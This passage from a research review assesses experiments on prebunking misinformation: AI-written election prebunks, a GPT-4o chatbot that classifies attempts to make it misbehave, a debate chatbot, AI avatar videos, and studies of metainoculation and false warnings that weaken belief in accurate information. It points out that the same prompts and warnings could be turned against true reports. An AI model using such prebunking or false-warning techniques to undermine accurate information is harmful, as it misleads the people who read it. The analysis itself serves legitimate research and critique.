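Claude also wrote the placebo, an article on how remote work is changing city planning. The researchers gave Claude a prebunk to copy, so the placebo has much the same form. It warns of headlines announcing the death of downtown, corrects a claim that 70% of downtown offices are empty, and advises readers to distrust sensational stories. The control group therefore also got a mild lesson in scepticism about the news. Comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the election content, but the whole prebunk might have had a slightly larger effect compared with reading nothing.

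The conditions favoured the prebunks in two other ways. Participants read the attack within minutes of the prebunk. The prompt also included the attack article, so Claude could prepare readers for the exact text they were about to see. McGuire found that a refutation gave immediate protection only against the arguments it had addressed. An election office that expects a rumour but has not yet seen it in print would have less information for writing a prebunk.

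### Effects on belief

Among people who read the placebo, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 after the Breitbart article. Among people who read the prebunk, it went from 4.85 to 4.78. The standardised effect was small (d = −0.23). After adjustment for differences between the groups, the prebunk lowered belief by 0.55 points on the 10-point scale relative to the placebo. Most of this difference arose because the article persuaded people in the placebo group. The prebunk mainly kept belief from rising and did little to reduce it.

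The effect was similar across parties, although about 76% of Republicans rated their belief in the rumour above 5 before reading anything, compared with about 21% of Democrats. The Republican share rose to 82% after the placebo and the attack, but fell to 74% after the prebunk and the attack. Linegar and colleagues looked for backlash, in which a prebunk makes believers believe the rumour more strongly, and found none.

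The results varied by rumour. The voter roll article, which reported that nearly 2,400 registered voters in New Jersey were listed as 105 or older, was the most persuasive. Belief in that rumour rose from 4.78 to 5.79 in the placebo group, but only from 4.68 to 4.73 in the prebunk group. For the blue shift rumour, the prebunk made no clear difference. Belief fell slightly even in the placebo group, from 5.21 to 5.07, so there was no increase for the prebunk to prevent. The blue shift article was an interview with Hans von Spakovsky of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, who raised suspicions about the count and then said he had no evidence of misconduct. Comparisons between rumours are rough because only a fifth of the participants read about each one.

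At the follow-up, the prebunk's effect on belief had shrunk to 0.17 points (d = −0.07), which was still statistically significant. It shrank partly because the attack's effect had also worn off. Placebo participants who answered both surveys had started at 4.82 and were now at 4.87, so hardly any damage remained for the prebunk to have prevented. The follow-up did not include a second attack, so it measured how long the difference in belief lasted rather than how long people could resist a new article, which is the question in Maertens's work on booster sessions.

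Confidence in the national count fell in both groups, from 6.62 to 6.25 with the placebo and from 6.69 to 6.52 with the prebunk. The prebunk made the fall smaller, by 0.19 points after adjustment, so the greater confidence in elections reported on the preprint's title page is relative to the placebo group. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.015 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Linegar and colleagues suggest that facts about one rumour are enough to counter that rumour but not a settled distrust of elections.

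### Articles with and without human review

*Royal Society Open Science* published the study in August 2026, and WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation* describes it as a scalable way to generate prebunks rapidly. That description depends on a second finding, reported in the preprint, that articles written entirely by the AI worked as well as those humans had reviewed. According to the preprint, institutions could therefore produce prebunks "at machine speed".

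The evidence for this is weak. Linegar and colleagues did not preregister the comparison (commit to it publicly before collecting the data), and they did not write two versions of a prebunk against the same rumour. The human-reviewed group seems to consist of the voter fraud article alone, because its estimated effect (−0.477) almost exactly matches that for the voter fraud rumour (−0.476). If so, the comparison is between one article on one rumour and four articles on four others.

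Those four rumours also came with different attacks. Other things equal, placebo readers in the AI-only group ended up believing their rumours 0.24 points more strongly than placebo readers in the voter fraud group. The AI-only prebunks may have looked effective partly because they faced attacks that left more damage to prevent.

With that caveat, the AI-only articles lowered belief by 0.10 points more than the human-reviewed one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 points more to 0.19 points less, so the AI-only articles could be more effective, or about two fifths less effective, than the human-reviewed one. The human-reviewed article raised confidence in the national election more, by 0.31 points compared with about 0.16 for the AI-only articles, though chance could explain the difference. The preprint's summary treats the failure to find a difference as a finding that the articles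 are equally effective, which is a stronger claim.

Even for the AI-only articles, experts had refined the prompt, chosen the official facts and approved the example that the model imitated. The result supports reusing a carefully made template within one subject. It provides little evidence about campaigns that ask a model for prebunks without such preparation, and none about prebunks written by humans, which the experiment did not include. Linegar and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a human-written comparison in the preprint, but in their 2026 paper they describe the earlier result as showing no evidence that AI-written articles were less effective than "human ones".

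Persuasion is also the wrong test of human review, because editors check a text mainly to catch mistakes, and an article with mistakes can still persuade. The human-reviewed article contains a mistake about a recount in Maricopa County, Arizona, where a company called Cyber Ninjas found 99 more votes for Joe Biden and 261 fewer for Donald Trump. The article gives the difference as 0.0017% of the votes cast. The county had 2.1 million ballots, so the right figure is about 0.017%, ten times as high.

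The slip does not affect the argument, since the share is tiny either way. But it makes the discrepancy look smaller than it was, as the prompt leads the model to do, and reviewers who knew the subject did not correct it. A critic who spotted it could use it against the whole article. To learn what review contributes, researchers would need to give people reviewed and unreviewed versions of the same prebunk and have independent fact-checkers count the errors in each.

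### A chatbot in the last days of the campaign

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, ran their test at a harder time, the end of the 2024 US presidential campaign. YouGov surveyed 5,432 registered voters between 24 October and 4 November, the day before the election, and 4,385 of them again between 11 and 15 November, after Trump had won.

This time there were two topics with two rumours each. The rumours about voter fraud were that non-citizens could decide the result in Arizona and in Nevada. Those about voter rolls were about dead people on the rolls in New Mexico and voters supposedly more than 150 years old. Each participant received either the prebunks for one topic or a placebo about making a plan to vote and the voting rights of people with criminal convictions. All then read two published articles promoting the rumours in their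 topic. The researchers did not present these articles as true, but did not correct them afterwards either, partly because repeating a false claim to correct it might reinforce it.

OpenAI's GPT-4o produced all the material. The researchers randomly assigned about 90% of participants to a chatbot and 10% to written articles, and the final groups had 4,808 and 624 people. They already had evidence that articles worked and wanted a precise estimate for the chatbot, so the small article group served as a benchmark.

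The chatbot consisted of three agents, which are separate calls to the model with different jobs:

1. The first agent classified each message from the participant. It looked for answers to the last question, new questions, disagreement, frustration, and attempts to make the chatbot misbehave.
2. The second kept track of a fixed script and decided whether to ask a follow-up question, repeat the last one or move on.
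3. The third wrote the reply, using the conversation so far, the text of the prebunk articles, facts from CISA and the second agent's instructions.

Following a script, the chatbot first asked whether the participant wanted a refresher on claims of election fraud. It then presented the first prebunk and asked for a reaction, did the same with the second, and finally asked whether the participant's thinking about such claims had changed. Participants could skip questions. The script kept the conversations closer to a survey interview than to free discussion and ensured that every completed conversation covered the same arguments.

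The prebunks lowered belief in the targeted rumours by 0.320 points immediately and 0.200 points at follow-up. In the placebo group, belief rose by about 0.19 points after the attack articles, while in the prebunk group it fell by about 0.13. The immediate effect was around 0.3 points for Democrats, independents and Republicans alike.

The table compares the main effects of the two experiments. Each effect is a statistically adjusted difference from the placebo group on a scale from 0 to 10.

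| Effect of the prebunk on | Immediately | At follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the targeted rumour, August | −0.551 | −0.167 |
| Belief in the targeted rumours, October–November | −0.320 | −0.200 |
| Confidence in the national election, August | +0.189 | +0.015 (not significant) |
| Confidence in the national election, October–November | +0.163 | +0.077 (not significant) |

The lasting effect on belief is therefore about a fifth of a point in both experiments, which is small for any one person. Linegar and colleagues consider effects of a few tenths of a point worthwhile because an election office could give the prebunks to very many people at little cost, and because the second experiment took place while voters were hearing a lot about the election.

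About a third of the 8,093 people assigned to groups in the second experiment did not finish the survey, and dropout was slightly higher among those assigned to receive prebunks (34%) than placebos (32%). If the extra people who left were the ones the prebunks had failed to convince, the prebunks would look more effective than they were. Linegar and colleagues calculated how far such selective dropout could have distorted the result. Under their assumptions, the immediate effect on belief lies between −0.14 and −0.48, so the prebunks still worked.

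The gain in election confidence may have disappeared for a different reason than in August. In the well-known "winner effect", supporters of the winning side become more confident that the election was fair. Republicans were slightly less confident than otherwise similar Democrats before the vote, but 0.8 points more confident after Trump's victory. That swing of about one point was six times the immediate effect of the prebunks, which made any remaining benefit hard to detect. The benefit may also have faded, as it had in August.

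### Chatbot and article compared

Linegar and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that the chatbot would work better than the article. A conversation can answer a person's own doubts, and inoculation researchers often expect active formats to work better than passive ones. But the article had the larger estimated effect on belief in the rumours, lowering it by 0.61 points compared with 0.27 for the chatbot. The chatbot raised confidence in the national election by 0.16 points, while the article did not raise it.

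| Immediate effect on | Article | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the targeted rumours | −0.610 (−0.92 to −0.30) | −0.268 (−0.38 to −0.16) |
| Confidence in the national election | 0.000 (−0.20 to 0.20) | +0.162 (0.09 to 0.23) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors. The article's intervals are wide because so few people read one. The difference between the formats' effects on belief is just short of statistical significance. It shrinks slightly when the analysis includes people who answered the questions but did not complete the survey properly. The article's effect is then −0.50, and the chatbot's is unchanged. These results do not establish that articles are better than chatbots. But the article's estimate is close to the 0.55 points found in the August experiment, and nothing in these data suggests that an election office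 needs a chatbot to reduce belief in a rumour.

The chatbot's main weakness may have been that many people barely talked to it. Most had to leave the survey for another site to reach it, then come back. Of the 4,808 people sent to the chatbot, 1,480 (31%) sent fewer than three messages, and many of those can have seen little, if any, of the prebunk. The estimates above include everyone sent to the chatbot. That is the right way to judge the effect of offering people a chatbot, but it doesn't cleanly test conversation against reading.

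When Linegar and colleagues excluded people who had barely engaged with their chatbot or article, the overall effect on belief grew from −0.32 to −0.46. The larger figure is less trustworthy because people chose whether to engage, and those who kept chatting about election fraud may have been easier to persuade. Engagement also depended on the subject, as 71% of Republicans engaged with the placebo chatbot but only 64% with the one that challenged the rumours. Republicans also believed the rumours most, so a chatbot outside a paid survey might reach even fewer of the people it was meant for.

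The two formats used the same source texts, but the chatbot could also draw on what GPT-4o had learned in training when it answered questions. The experiment thus compares two ways of delivering the same core material, though participants may not all have received the same facts.

### Rumours outside the prebunk

The second experiment also tested whether prebunks reduced belief in rumours they did not target. Participants who had received prebunks about voter fraud also rated a rumour about voter rolls, and vice versa. Belief in the untargeted rumours fell by 0.480 points immediately and by 0.436 at follow-up. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as a sign of broader resistance, like the wider protection McGuire found after a delay of some days.

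The prebunk probably did not work better on rumours it didn't mention than on the one it refuted, although the paper's figures appear to show this. The paper describes both measures as running from 0 to 10, but its regression tables imply that the average score for untargeted rumours before the experiment was between 9 and 10, about twice the 4.7 for targeted ones. On a 10-point scale, that would mean almost everybody was certain the untargeted rumours were true. More likely, this measure adds two items together and runs from 0 to 20. The drop would then be about 0.24 points per item, somewhat less than the 0.32 for targeted rumours. The effect on untargeted rumours would still be substantial, and it had barely faded by the follow-up.

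There are at least two possible explanations. Participants may have become more discerning by learning something that applies to both topics, which are closely related because both concern ineligible people on the rolls or at the polls. They may have learned, for example, how many safeguards the system has, or to compare a suspicious figure with the total vote. Or participants may have developed a response bias, becoming less willing to believe any report of trouble with an election. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations by testing only false rumours.

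### True reports of election problems

To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to also ask about real problems, such as a machine that had miscounted or a court that had found a security flaw. As far as the published results show, they didn't do this in either experiment. The second experiment measured belief in false rumours and confidence in the count.

The first experiment came somewhat closer. Participants rated five "true election facts" beforehand and again at the follow-up, and according to the preprint, the prebunks increased belief in such facts. Its text and tables don't include the wording of the facts or the size of the increase. Labels in the data file link the facts to CISA, whose page paired each rumour with a correction. If the facts were reassurances about how officials protect elections, people who had become too trusting would also have been more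 likely to agree with them.

Confidence in elections has the same limitation as a measure. Both experiments treat a rise in confidence as a success, which is reasonable when the rumour is false and the votes were counted properly. If officials had lost ballots, voters would be wrong to become more confident. The winner effect shows that confidence follows the evidence only loosely, since Republicans became far more confident within days even though nothing had changed in how officials counted their votes.

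The gap is more than theoretical because the attack articles contained accurate information. The Breitbart article about hacking relied on reports by the Associated Press and the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* that some machines record votes in barcodes that voters cannot read. It also quoted a federal judge, Amy Totenberg, who had written that Georgia's new system had serious security vulnerabilities. Nobody asked participants afterwards whether they believed what she had written. The reports and the judge's statement do not show that anyone hacked an election, and participants who rejected that conclusion were right. But the prebunk described a wild story from a whistleblower and called such claims baseless, without mentioning barcodes or court orders.

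Readers could easily apply the lesson too broadly. Two of the five prebunks, on hacking and voting machines, use a whistleblower from a voting machine company as the example of a false source. Several also include advice to distrust anonymous sources and check claims with election officials. This advice is sensible for most election rumours, but it would also give readers a reason to doubt a genuine whistleblower whose complaint was about those officials.

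Neither experiment included a condition in which the model wrote a prebunk against an accurate report and participants then read that report. The results therefore don't show whether the method would protect a false belief as well as a true one, or whether Claude or GPT-4o would have agreed to write such a prebunk. The prompt would have needed little change. Another of the Breitbart articles reported that Antrim County in Michigan had at first wrongly credited Biden with thousands of votes, an error that officials made and later corrected. An accurate early report of that error could have been used as the input article just as easily as a false one.

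## Prebunking through AI conversations and AI presenters

In the election experiments, a model wrote the prebunks and the chatbot delivered them from a script. Researchers have also tested giving AI a larger role in delivery, with a chatbot that argues with people until they work out their own defence of a belief, or an AI avatar that presents a video in place of a person. Others have tested what people can still do once the AI is no longer available.

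### Arguing with a chatbot

*Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes MindFort, a website where people practise defending a belief against Forty, a chatbot that runs on GPT-4o. Forty first presents a misconception as if it were true, for instance that daily brushing damages tooth enamel. When the user disagrees, Forty asks for reasons and then for evidence, and mostly avoids supplying the refutation itself. When one participant asked for sources, Forty told them to look for some themselves, saying that searching would make it easier to resist misinformation on their own.

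The experiment had four lessons, on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, protecting nature, and dental hygiene. Each participant prepared for one lesson with the chatbot and for the others in three different ways:

- Reading meant spending at least three minutes on an essay that gave reasons for the belief and mentioned no misconceptions, much like McGuire's supportive defence.
- Writing meant researching four misconceptions and refuting them in at least 400 characters, without using AI.
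- In the control lesson, participants did nothing.

Straight after preparing, participants read a five-paragraph attack message that included misused citations. They rated their certainty on McGuire's 15-point scale before and after the attack. Szabó and colleagues recruited 65 people and analysed data from 61.

| Preparation | Average change in certainty after the attack | Difference from control, allowing for people and topics |
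|---|---|---|
| None (control) | −2.18 | |
| Reading | −1.80 | +0.45 |
| Writing | −1.62 | +0.04 |
| Chatbot | −0.50 | +0.32 |

In the middle column, people lost the least certainty with the chatbot. The difference from no preparation was significant, but the differences from reading and writing could be chance, and an overall test of whether the four conditions differed was not significant (p = 0.09). Szabó and colleagues then subtracted each person's loss in the control lesson, to account for some people being easier to persuade than others. On this measure the chatbot beat both reading and writing in one-to-one comparisons, but the overall test was again not significant (p = 0.64).

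The last column comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between topics as well as people. In this model, none of the three methods differs significantly from no preparation, and reading does slightly better than the chatbot. The effect of the attacks varied greatly by topic. The attack on exercise lowered people's certainty by 3.1 points on average, but the attack on dental hygiene lowered it by only 0.22, so there was almost no loss for preparation to prevent on that topic.

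The chatbot's loss of 0.50 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's results by topic. Chatbot users lost 3.17 points on exercise, 2.58 on binge drinking, 0.29 on nature and nothing on dental hygiene. Those losses average about 1.5 points, three times the overall loss. The difference is probably because Szabó and colleagues removed outliers before they compared the methods. If most chatbot users hardly changed their minds, the few the chatbot failed to protect, whose certainty fell sharply, would count as outliers.

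Some features of the design may have made the chatbot less effective. The attack came without the delay that had helped in some of McGuire's experiments. Forty also had to attack the belief while helping the user defend it, and one participant complained that it "seemed to change its position". Szabó and colleagues suggest using a separate chatbot for each role.

The University of Oulu's *Research* announcement of May 2026 describes the chatbot as more effective than reading or writing, and as a way to hold such conversations "at population scale". The experiment had 61 participants, and its results depend on the choice of test. It justifies a larger trial of the method but does not show that the method works better than an essay.

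### Which beliefs the chatbot defends

Szabó and colleagues themselves chose accurate beliefs that most people already held, such as that a lack of exercise can worsen mental health problems. The first rating measures whether a participant agrees with the belief. None of the stages they describe checks whether the belief is true.

Their instructions also tell Forty to build on the user's own reasoning and reinforce the user's views instead of searching for new angles. If a user entered a false belief, the same instructions would favour reinforcing it. GPT-4o might object, but the experiment didn't test whether it would.

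Asking people to look for evidence offers some protection, because someone defending a falsehood may discover that it is false. But Forty asks only for evidence against the misconception. In one conversation about brushing, a participant looked into abrasive toothpastes and reported that some whitening ingredients could damage enamel, which partly supports the misconception. Forty praised the research and replied that regular brushing was still important. That is good advice, but the researchers had decided on the conclusion before the participant looked anything up.

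### An AI avatar in place of a person

Presenting is a simpler task than debating. PERIL's *Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online* (2026) describes two randomised experiments on technique-based videos about antisemitic narratives. PERIL, an extremism research lab at American University, worked with the non-profit Boundless.

The first experiment included 2,394 American adults. The videos taught viewers to recognise manufactured doubt, a technique common in Holocaust denial that uses misleading questions to undermine settled facts. PERIL compared videos presented by a human creator with videos presented by an AI avatar, which was clearly labelled as AI-generated. It also compared 20-second videos with 45-second ones. A comparison group watched no video. Participants then looked for the technique in posts, including new ones unrelated to antisemitism.

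The avatar taught people to recognise the technique as well as the human did, although viewers liked and trusted it noticeably less. PERIL concludes that the benefit comes from the content, not the messenger. This may be true for participants paid to watch a video, but people on social media can scroll past a presenter they distrust. Most users reached by van der Linden's Instagram clip watched less than half of it, so an avatar that is even slightly less appealing could lose much of its audience.

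The table shows how many people recognised the technique in a new, unrelated post.

| Time of test | Watched a video | Watched nothing | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 72% | 43% | 29 |
| After about 2 weeks | 72% | 58% | 14 |
| After about 4½ weeks | 75% | 63% | 12 |

The gap more than halved because the people who had watched nothing got better, while the viewers did not get worse. The improvement probably came from practice on the earlier tests, though some weaker participants may also have dropped out. The viewers stayed ahead for a month, but practice could have helped them too and hidden some forgetting, so the results don't show how much of the original lesson they remembered.

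The avatar's 20-second video worked well at first, but its effect held up less well over time than that of the longer video. In Maertens's experiments, the short video held up at least as well as the longer one. PERIL recommends more tests of short AI videos before they are widely used.

After four and a half weeks, 57% of viewers could not recall the video, but they still recognised the technique more often than people who had never seen one. This does not necessarily contradict Maertens's finding about memory, since someone may forget watching a video and still remember what it taught.

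The second experiment, with 3,698 adults, covered three more techniques. Recognition in a new post rose from 43% to 73% for scapegoating, from 23% to 58% for false causation (blaming one group for a broad social trend), and from 66% to 87% for collective blame. According to PERIL, a stricter check showed that viewers were not just calling everything manipulative, which was a problem in the EU surveys. PERIL gives no figures for this check and does not report belief in accurate claims.

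The video on collective blame was meant to counter the claim that all Jews are responsible for what the Israeli government does, but people who watched it found that claim slightly more credible. PERIL got the same result when it repeated the test and when it tried a slightly different script. Viewers also became much better at spotting the technique, so the video would have looked successful if PERIL had measured only recognition.

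### What people can do without the assistant

After watching an avatar or a video, people have to apply the lesson themselves. A conversational assistant can check claims for them, but they may learn little from that.

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested this with 67 adults in the United States and Britain over four weeks. It was a test of debunking, because participants saw each item before the AI discussed it. In three sessions, two weeks apart, they did the following:

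1. They judged four news headlines with pictures, two of them real and two fabricated.
2. They discussed the same four items with a GPT-4o chatbot, for up to nine exchanges each, and judged them again. The chatbot could search Google, and its prompt was adapted from one that had reduced belief in conspiracy theories.
3. They judged new items without help.

Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points when people discussed an item with the chatbot. When they started out wrong, they changed their answer in 81% of conversations. The chatbot was unusually reliable because Rani and colleagues had tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. A real assistant would sometimes persuade people of a wrong answer.

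None of this made people better at judging new items on their own. Their accuracy at the start of the last session was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first, a difference that could be due to chance. At the end of the last session, after they had used the chatbot, it was 15.3 points lower than at the same stage of the first. Nearly all of that decline came from fabricated items. Accuracy on real items stayed about the same, so people had become worse at catching fakes rather than more suspicious of everything.

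It is not surprising that belief in falsehoods fell while the underlying skill did not improve. The chatbot gave people evidence about one item, such as search results about a particular event, which did not help them judge the next. It also did the searching and checked the pictures for signs of manipulation, so people got little practice at either. One participant, who at first thought the chatbot offered useful ideas, wrote in the final session of having been "fairly passive" while it checked the stories. Participants also expressed agreement with the chatbot more often, with the rate rising from 21% to 28.5% by the researchers' keyword count.

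This is good evidence that people depended on the assistant for their better answers, but weaker evidence that it damaged their judgement. Rani and colleagues had no group that did the same task for a month without AI, so boredom or tiredness could explain some of the decline. People did better at the start of a session than the decline at the end would suggest, which also fits a temporary effect. Participants judged only four new items at the end of each session.

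A larger experiment did have such a comparison group, though it lasted only a week. In *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense*, Hoferer, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave some participants a browser extension that uses GPT-4o to highlight propaganda in news articles. Depending on the group, the extension explained the techniques, added factual context, or did both. About 500 people took part. One group had no help, and another read only an overview of 14 propaganda techniques.

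While people were using the tool, they scored higher on a critical thinking questionnaire than the group with no help, although the two groups were reading different articles. On the next article, without the tool, their scores fell and no longer differed from the other group's. A week later there was still no consistent benefit. Losing the tool did not leave people worse off than those who had never had it. Both experiments support the finding that help from an AI assistant does not turn into skill, but only Rani and colleagues found a decline.

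In both studies, people's impressions of what they had learned were unreliable. Users of the browser extension felt more aware of propaganda but were no better at identifying propagandistic statements. In the month-long study, 18 of the 67 participants at first doubted that the AI was teaching them anything but later believed it was, although the group's accuracy without help had not improved.

An assistant that asks questions might teach more than one that gives answers. Rani and colleagues used a language model to classify what the chatbot did in each conversation. People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions did somewhat better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), but not while using the chatbot. The finding is tentative because it was one of many correlations, and because the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the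 task. Forty is built on the same idea, but Szabó and colleagues tested people only on the belief they had just defended, so their experiment cannot show whether arguing with Forty helps anyone judge claims about a new subject.

Even direct teaching may not change how people reason about most claims. When participants in Guo and colleagues' study explained their ratings of false claims in their own words, those who had been briefed mentioned a technique from the briefing in 4.1% of explanations, compared with 1.3% for those who had not. PERIL's viewers were much better at recognising a technique, but they had been asked to look for one.

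### Cost, scale and authorship

The main argument for AI delivery is its low cost. Few trained people are available to hold inoculation conversations one to one, and a chatbot can hold any number of them. However, the conversations also take up users' time, which is limited. MindFort's four lessons took 75 minutes on average, and participants received £12. In the election experiment, many people barely used the chatbot even though they were being paid to take the survey.

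Watching a video takes less effort than having a conversation. PERIL says that AI videos are far cheaper and faster to produce and update, but gives no prices. Using an avatar does not make it cheaper to reach viewers. PERIL released its tested videos through TikTok and Instagram creators whom audiences already trusted. The videos drew 78,700 views, averaging about 34 seconds each. The need for testing also limits how quickly a campaign can release AI videos. Without testing before release, PERIL would not have discovered that the collective blame video backfired, and a campaign that made a new video for every rumour would need to test each one.

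None of these experiments directly compares inoculations written by AI with ones written by people. In MindFort, a researcher wrote the essays, but they differed from the chatbot in format and argued for the belief without refuting any objections. PERIL varied the presenter and does not report who wrote the scripts. In the election experiment by Linegar and colleagues, AI wrote the material for both formats.

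The closest comparison is a study of ordinary persuasion, *A comparison of the persuasiveness of human and ChatGPT generated pro-vaccine messages* (Xia, Song and Zhu, 2025), in which 60 people rated arguments for vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. GPT-4's messages were rated more persuasive on some topics, including side effects and stigma, and human-written ones on others. The ratings measure how convincing a message seems when people read it, but an inoculation has to work later, when someone argues the opposite.

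## Experiments that turned refutations and warnings against accurate messages

All these prebunks were meant to protect accurate beliefs or help people notice manipulation. Very few studies have tested whether the same methods can weaken belief in accurate information. The two closest experiments used material written by people. Banas and Miller (2013) warned participants against an accurate prebunk about the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Freeze and colleagues (2021) told readers of an accurate news article that it contained errors.

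### Inoculating people against an inoculation

Banas and Miller used *Loose Change: Final Cut*, a film arguing that the US government carried out the 9/11 attacks. A 40-minute excerpt served as the attack message. Their 312 participants went through three phases, which Bessarabova, Banas and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing inoculation’s effectiveness in motivating resistance to conspiracy propaganda*, later reused along with the texts:

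1. Participants gave their attitude to the claim that the government was behind the attacks.
2. They read a page of text. For some it was an inoculation against the film, and for the control group it was a history of sushi. Others read a metainoculation message before the inoculation.
3. They watched the excerpt and rated the position it argued for.

The inoculation warned participants that they might come across a compelling film that would make them rethink what they knew about 9/11, then refuted the conspiracy theory. The fact-based version corrected the theory's factual errors, while the logic-based version explained the fallacies in its reasoning.

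The metainoculation message did not dispute any of this. It explained how inoculation works and asked participants to consider both sides and "think for themselves", according to *Inoculation Theory Quick Look*, a briefing for US military planners (Kitsch, Cooley and colleagues, 2020).

Both inoculations worked well on their own. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies and found the largest effect for the fact-based inoculation (d = 1.31), which means that the average inoculated person resisted the film more than about 90% of the control group did. The logic-based inoculation had an effect of 0.91, which corresponds to about 82%.

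Metainoculation weakened both, but the size of the effect is less clear because O'Mahony and colleagues give a single figure of 0.58 for metainoculation with either version and do not explain which groups it compares. The figure could be the resistance that remained after metainoculation, compared with the control group, or the resistance that metainoculation removed. The table shows what each reading would imply.

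| Inoculation | Effect on its own | Share removed if 0.58 is what remained | Share removed if 0.58 is what was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-based | 1.31 | 56% | 44% |
| Logic-based | 0.91 | 36% | 64% |

On either reading, metainoculation removed between about a third and two thirds of the resistance. The review accordingly calls the effect moderate in its results section, but its discussion describes metainoculation as making the inoculation negligible and even useless, which neither reading supports. These estimates are rough because, with 312 people divided among at least five groups, each effect could easily be a third of a standard deviation larger or smaller.

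### Why this counts as a case against accurate information

The inoculation's main point, that the US government did not carry out the attacks, was true. Banas and Miller used another prebunk, the metainoculation message, to weaken the inoculation's effect. The film persuaded people more if they had read that message before the inoculation.

The metainoculation message worked without false statements. It accurately described a psychological method and then gave advice that most teachers would endorse, so a rule against false statements would not have stopped anyone from writing it. It resembles a technique-based prebunk in which the technique is inoculation itself. Like a lesson on scapegoating or false dichotomies, it can make people wary of honest messages that use the same form.

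According to Kitsch and colleagues, Banas and Miller wanted to help doctors, officials and educators whose audiences might be inoculated by less reputable sources. A doctor might, for example, warn parents that an anti-vaccine group will try to prepare them against medical advice. The experiment suggests that such a warning could work, but the inoculation weakened in the experiment was accurate, so an anti-vaccine group could presumably use the same message against the doctor.

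The experiment doesn't show that a false refutation can inoculate people against a true claim, because the metainoculation refuted nothing. It also doesn't show how the metainoculation worked. Participants may have recognised the inoculation as an attempt to influence them and discounted it, or they may have taken the advice to consider both sides as a reason to give the film a fair hearing. To distinguish these explanations, Banas and Miller would have needed a group that read the metainoculation and then watched the film with no inoculation in between. O'Mahony and colleagues list no such group.

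Other experiments in the same review suggest that the order of messages matters a great deal. In three comparisons, researchers prompted people to resist persuasion in general, and those people then reported less belief in conspiracy theories than the control group did, with effects from 0.30 to 0.56. The prompting seems to have helped when a conspiracy theory came next, while in Banas and Miller's experiment the next message was an accurate refutation.

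Bessarabova and colleagues tested the inoculation again on 319 students in the United States and Finland, using a 30-minute excerpt from the film. It worked equally well in both countries. Inoculated students rated the film's position about 0.4 standard deviations less favourably than the control group, after adjustment for initial attitudes and other differences. This effect is much smaller than the one Banas and Miller found, although the two analyses are not strictly comparable. The smaller result is also a reason for caution about the size of the metainoculation effect, which came from Banas and Miller's small experiment.

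Bessarabova and colleagues did not include a metainoculation group. No one appears to have published a replication of that part of the original experiment, so the main experimental evidence for metainoculation is still a single 2013 study.

### The tainted truth effect

The experiment by Freeze and colleagues grew out of research on eyewitnesses. In the 1970s, the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and her co-workers showed people an event and then gave them a description of it containing mistakes. Many later reported the mistakes as things they had seen. Other researchers tried to counter this effect by warning witnesses that the description was unreliable. Blank and Launay combined 25 studies of warnings given after the misleading description and found that they roughly halved the effect on average.

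Echterhoff and colleagues found in 2007 that these warnings also led witnesses to reject some details that the description had got right, especially minor or hard-to-remember ones. They called this the tainted truth effect. Suppose a witness sees a blue car leave the scene, then reads a report that also mentions a blue car. If someone tells her that the report contains errors, she may wonder whether she saw the colour or only read about it, and leave it out of her testimony.

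Psychologists explain the effect by source monitoring, the process of working out where a memory came from. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026) reviews evidence that warned witnesses take longer to answer questions about anything the description mentioned. The extra care helps them reject false details, but they may also reject a true detail that they both saw and read about, because it can feel as if it came from the discredited description.

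### Labelling accurate news as misleading

Politicians already dismiss accurate reports as fake news, and some governments publish false fact-checks of them. Freeze and colleagues studied how such warnings affect people who believe them. In April 2017, they recruited Americans online for what they described as a study of colour and memory, and analysed the answers of 434 participants.

Everyone watched four minutes of speeches in the US House of Representatives, on health care, Israeli settlements and the New York subway. After 22 unrelated questions, they read a news article about the speeches, in one of three versions:

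- The accurate article reported 20 facts from the speeches correctly.
- The partly false article got 11 of those facts wrong and the other 9 right.
- The vague article described the speeches without giving any of the facts.

About half of the participants then saw a warning that some of the information in the article was inaccurate. The warning was correct for the partly false article but not for the accurate one. Finally, participants took a multiple-choice test on what the speakers in the video had said. For each fact, they could also answer that none of the options was correct.

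People who read the vague article recognised 59% of the facts. The table shows how the warning changed the results for the other two articles.

| Facts tested | No warning | Warning | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate article, the 9 facts that were correct in both articles | 76% | 68% | −8.4 (p = 0.02) |
| Accurate article, the other 11 facts | 75% | 70% | −4.9 (p = 0.12) |
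| Partly false article, the 9 correct facts | 72% | 68% | −4.4 (p = 0.22) |
| Partly false article, the 11 altered facts | 46% | 52% | +6.0 (p = 0.06) |

The valid warning reduced how often people chose the article's false version of an altered fact from 33% to 25%. It did less to restore the correct answer, because people can reject a false detail without knowing what the speaker really said. The article's errors had lowered readers' scores on these facts by 13 points, and the warning recovered 6 of those points.

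The false warning did about as much harm. Reading the accurate article had raised scores by 16 or 17 points, and the warning removed about half of that gain on one set of facts and about a third on the other. Warned readers still did better than those who had seen only the vague article. They were also less sure of themselves, answering "none of the answers are correct" for about 15% of the questions, compared with about 7% without a warning.

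The evidence for the loss of memory is not strong. Only one of the three tests of accurate facts showed a statistically significant loss, and that loss did not differ significantly from the negligible change among people who had read the vague article. Comparing the two warnings on the same 11 facts gives more convincing evidence. The valid warning raised scores and the false one lowered them, a difference of 11 points that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.01). Freeze and colleagues excluded 115 people, mainly because they had not watched the whole video or had barely looked at the article.

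### Credibility and memory

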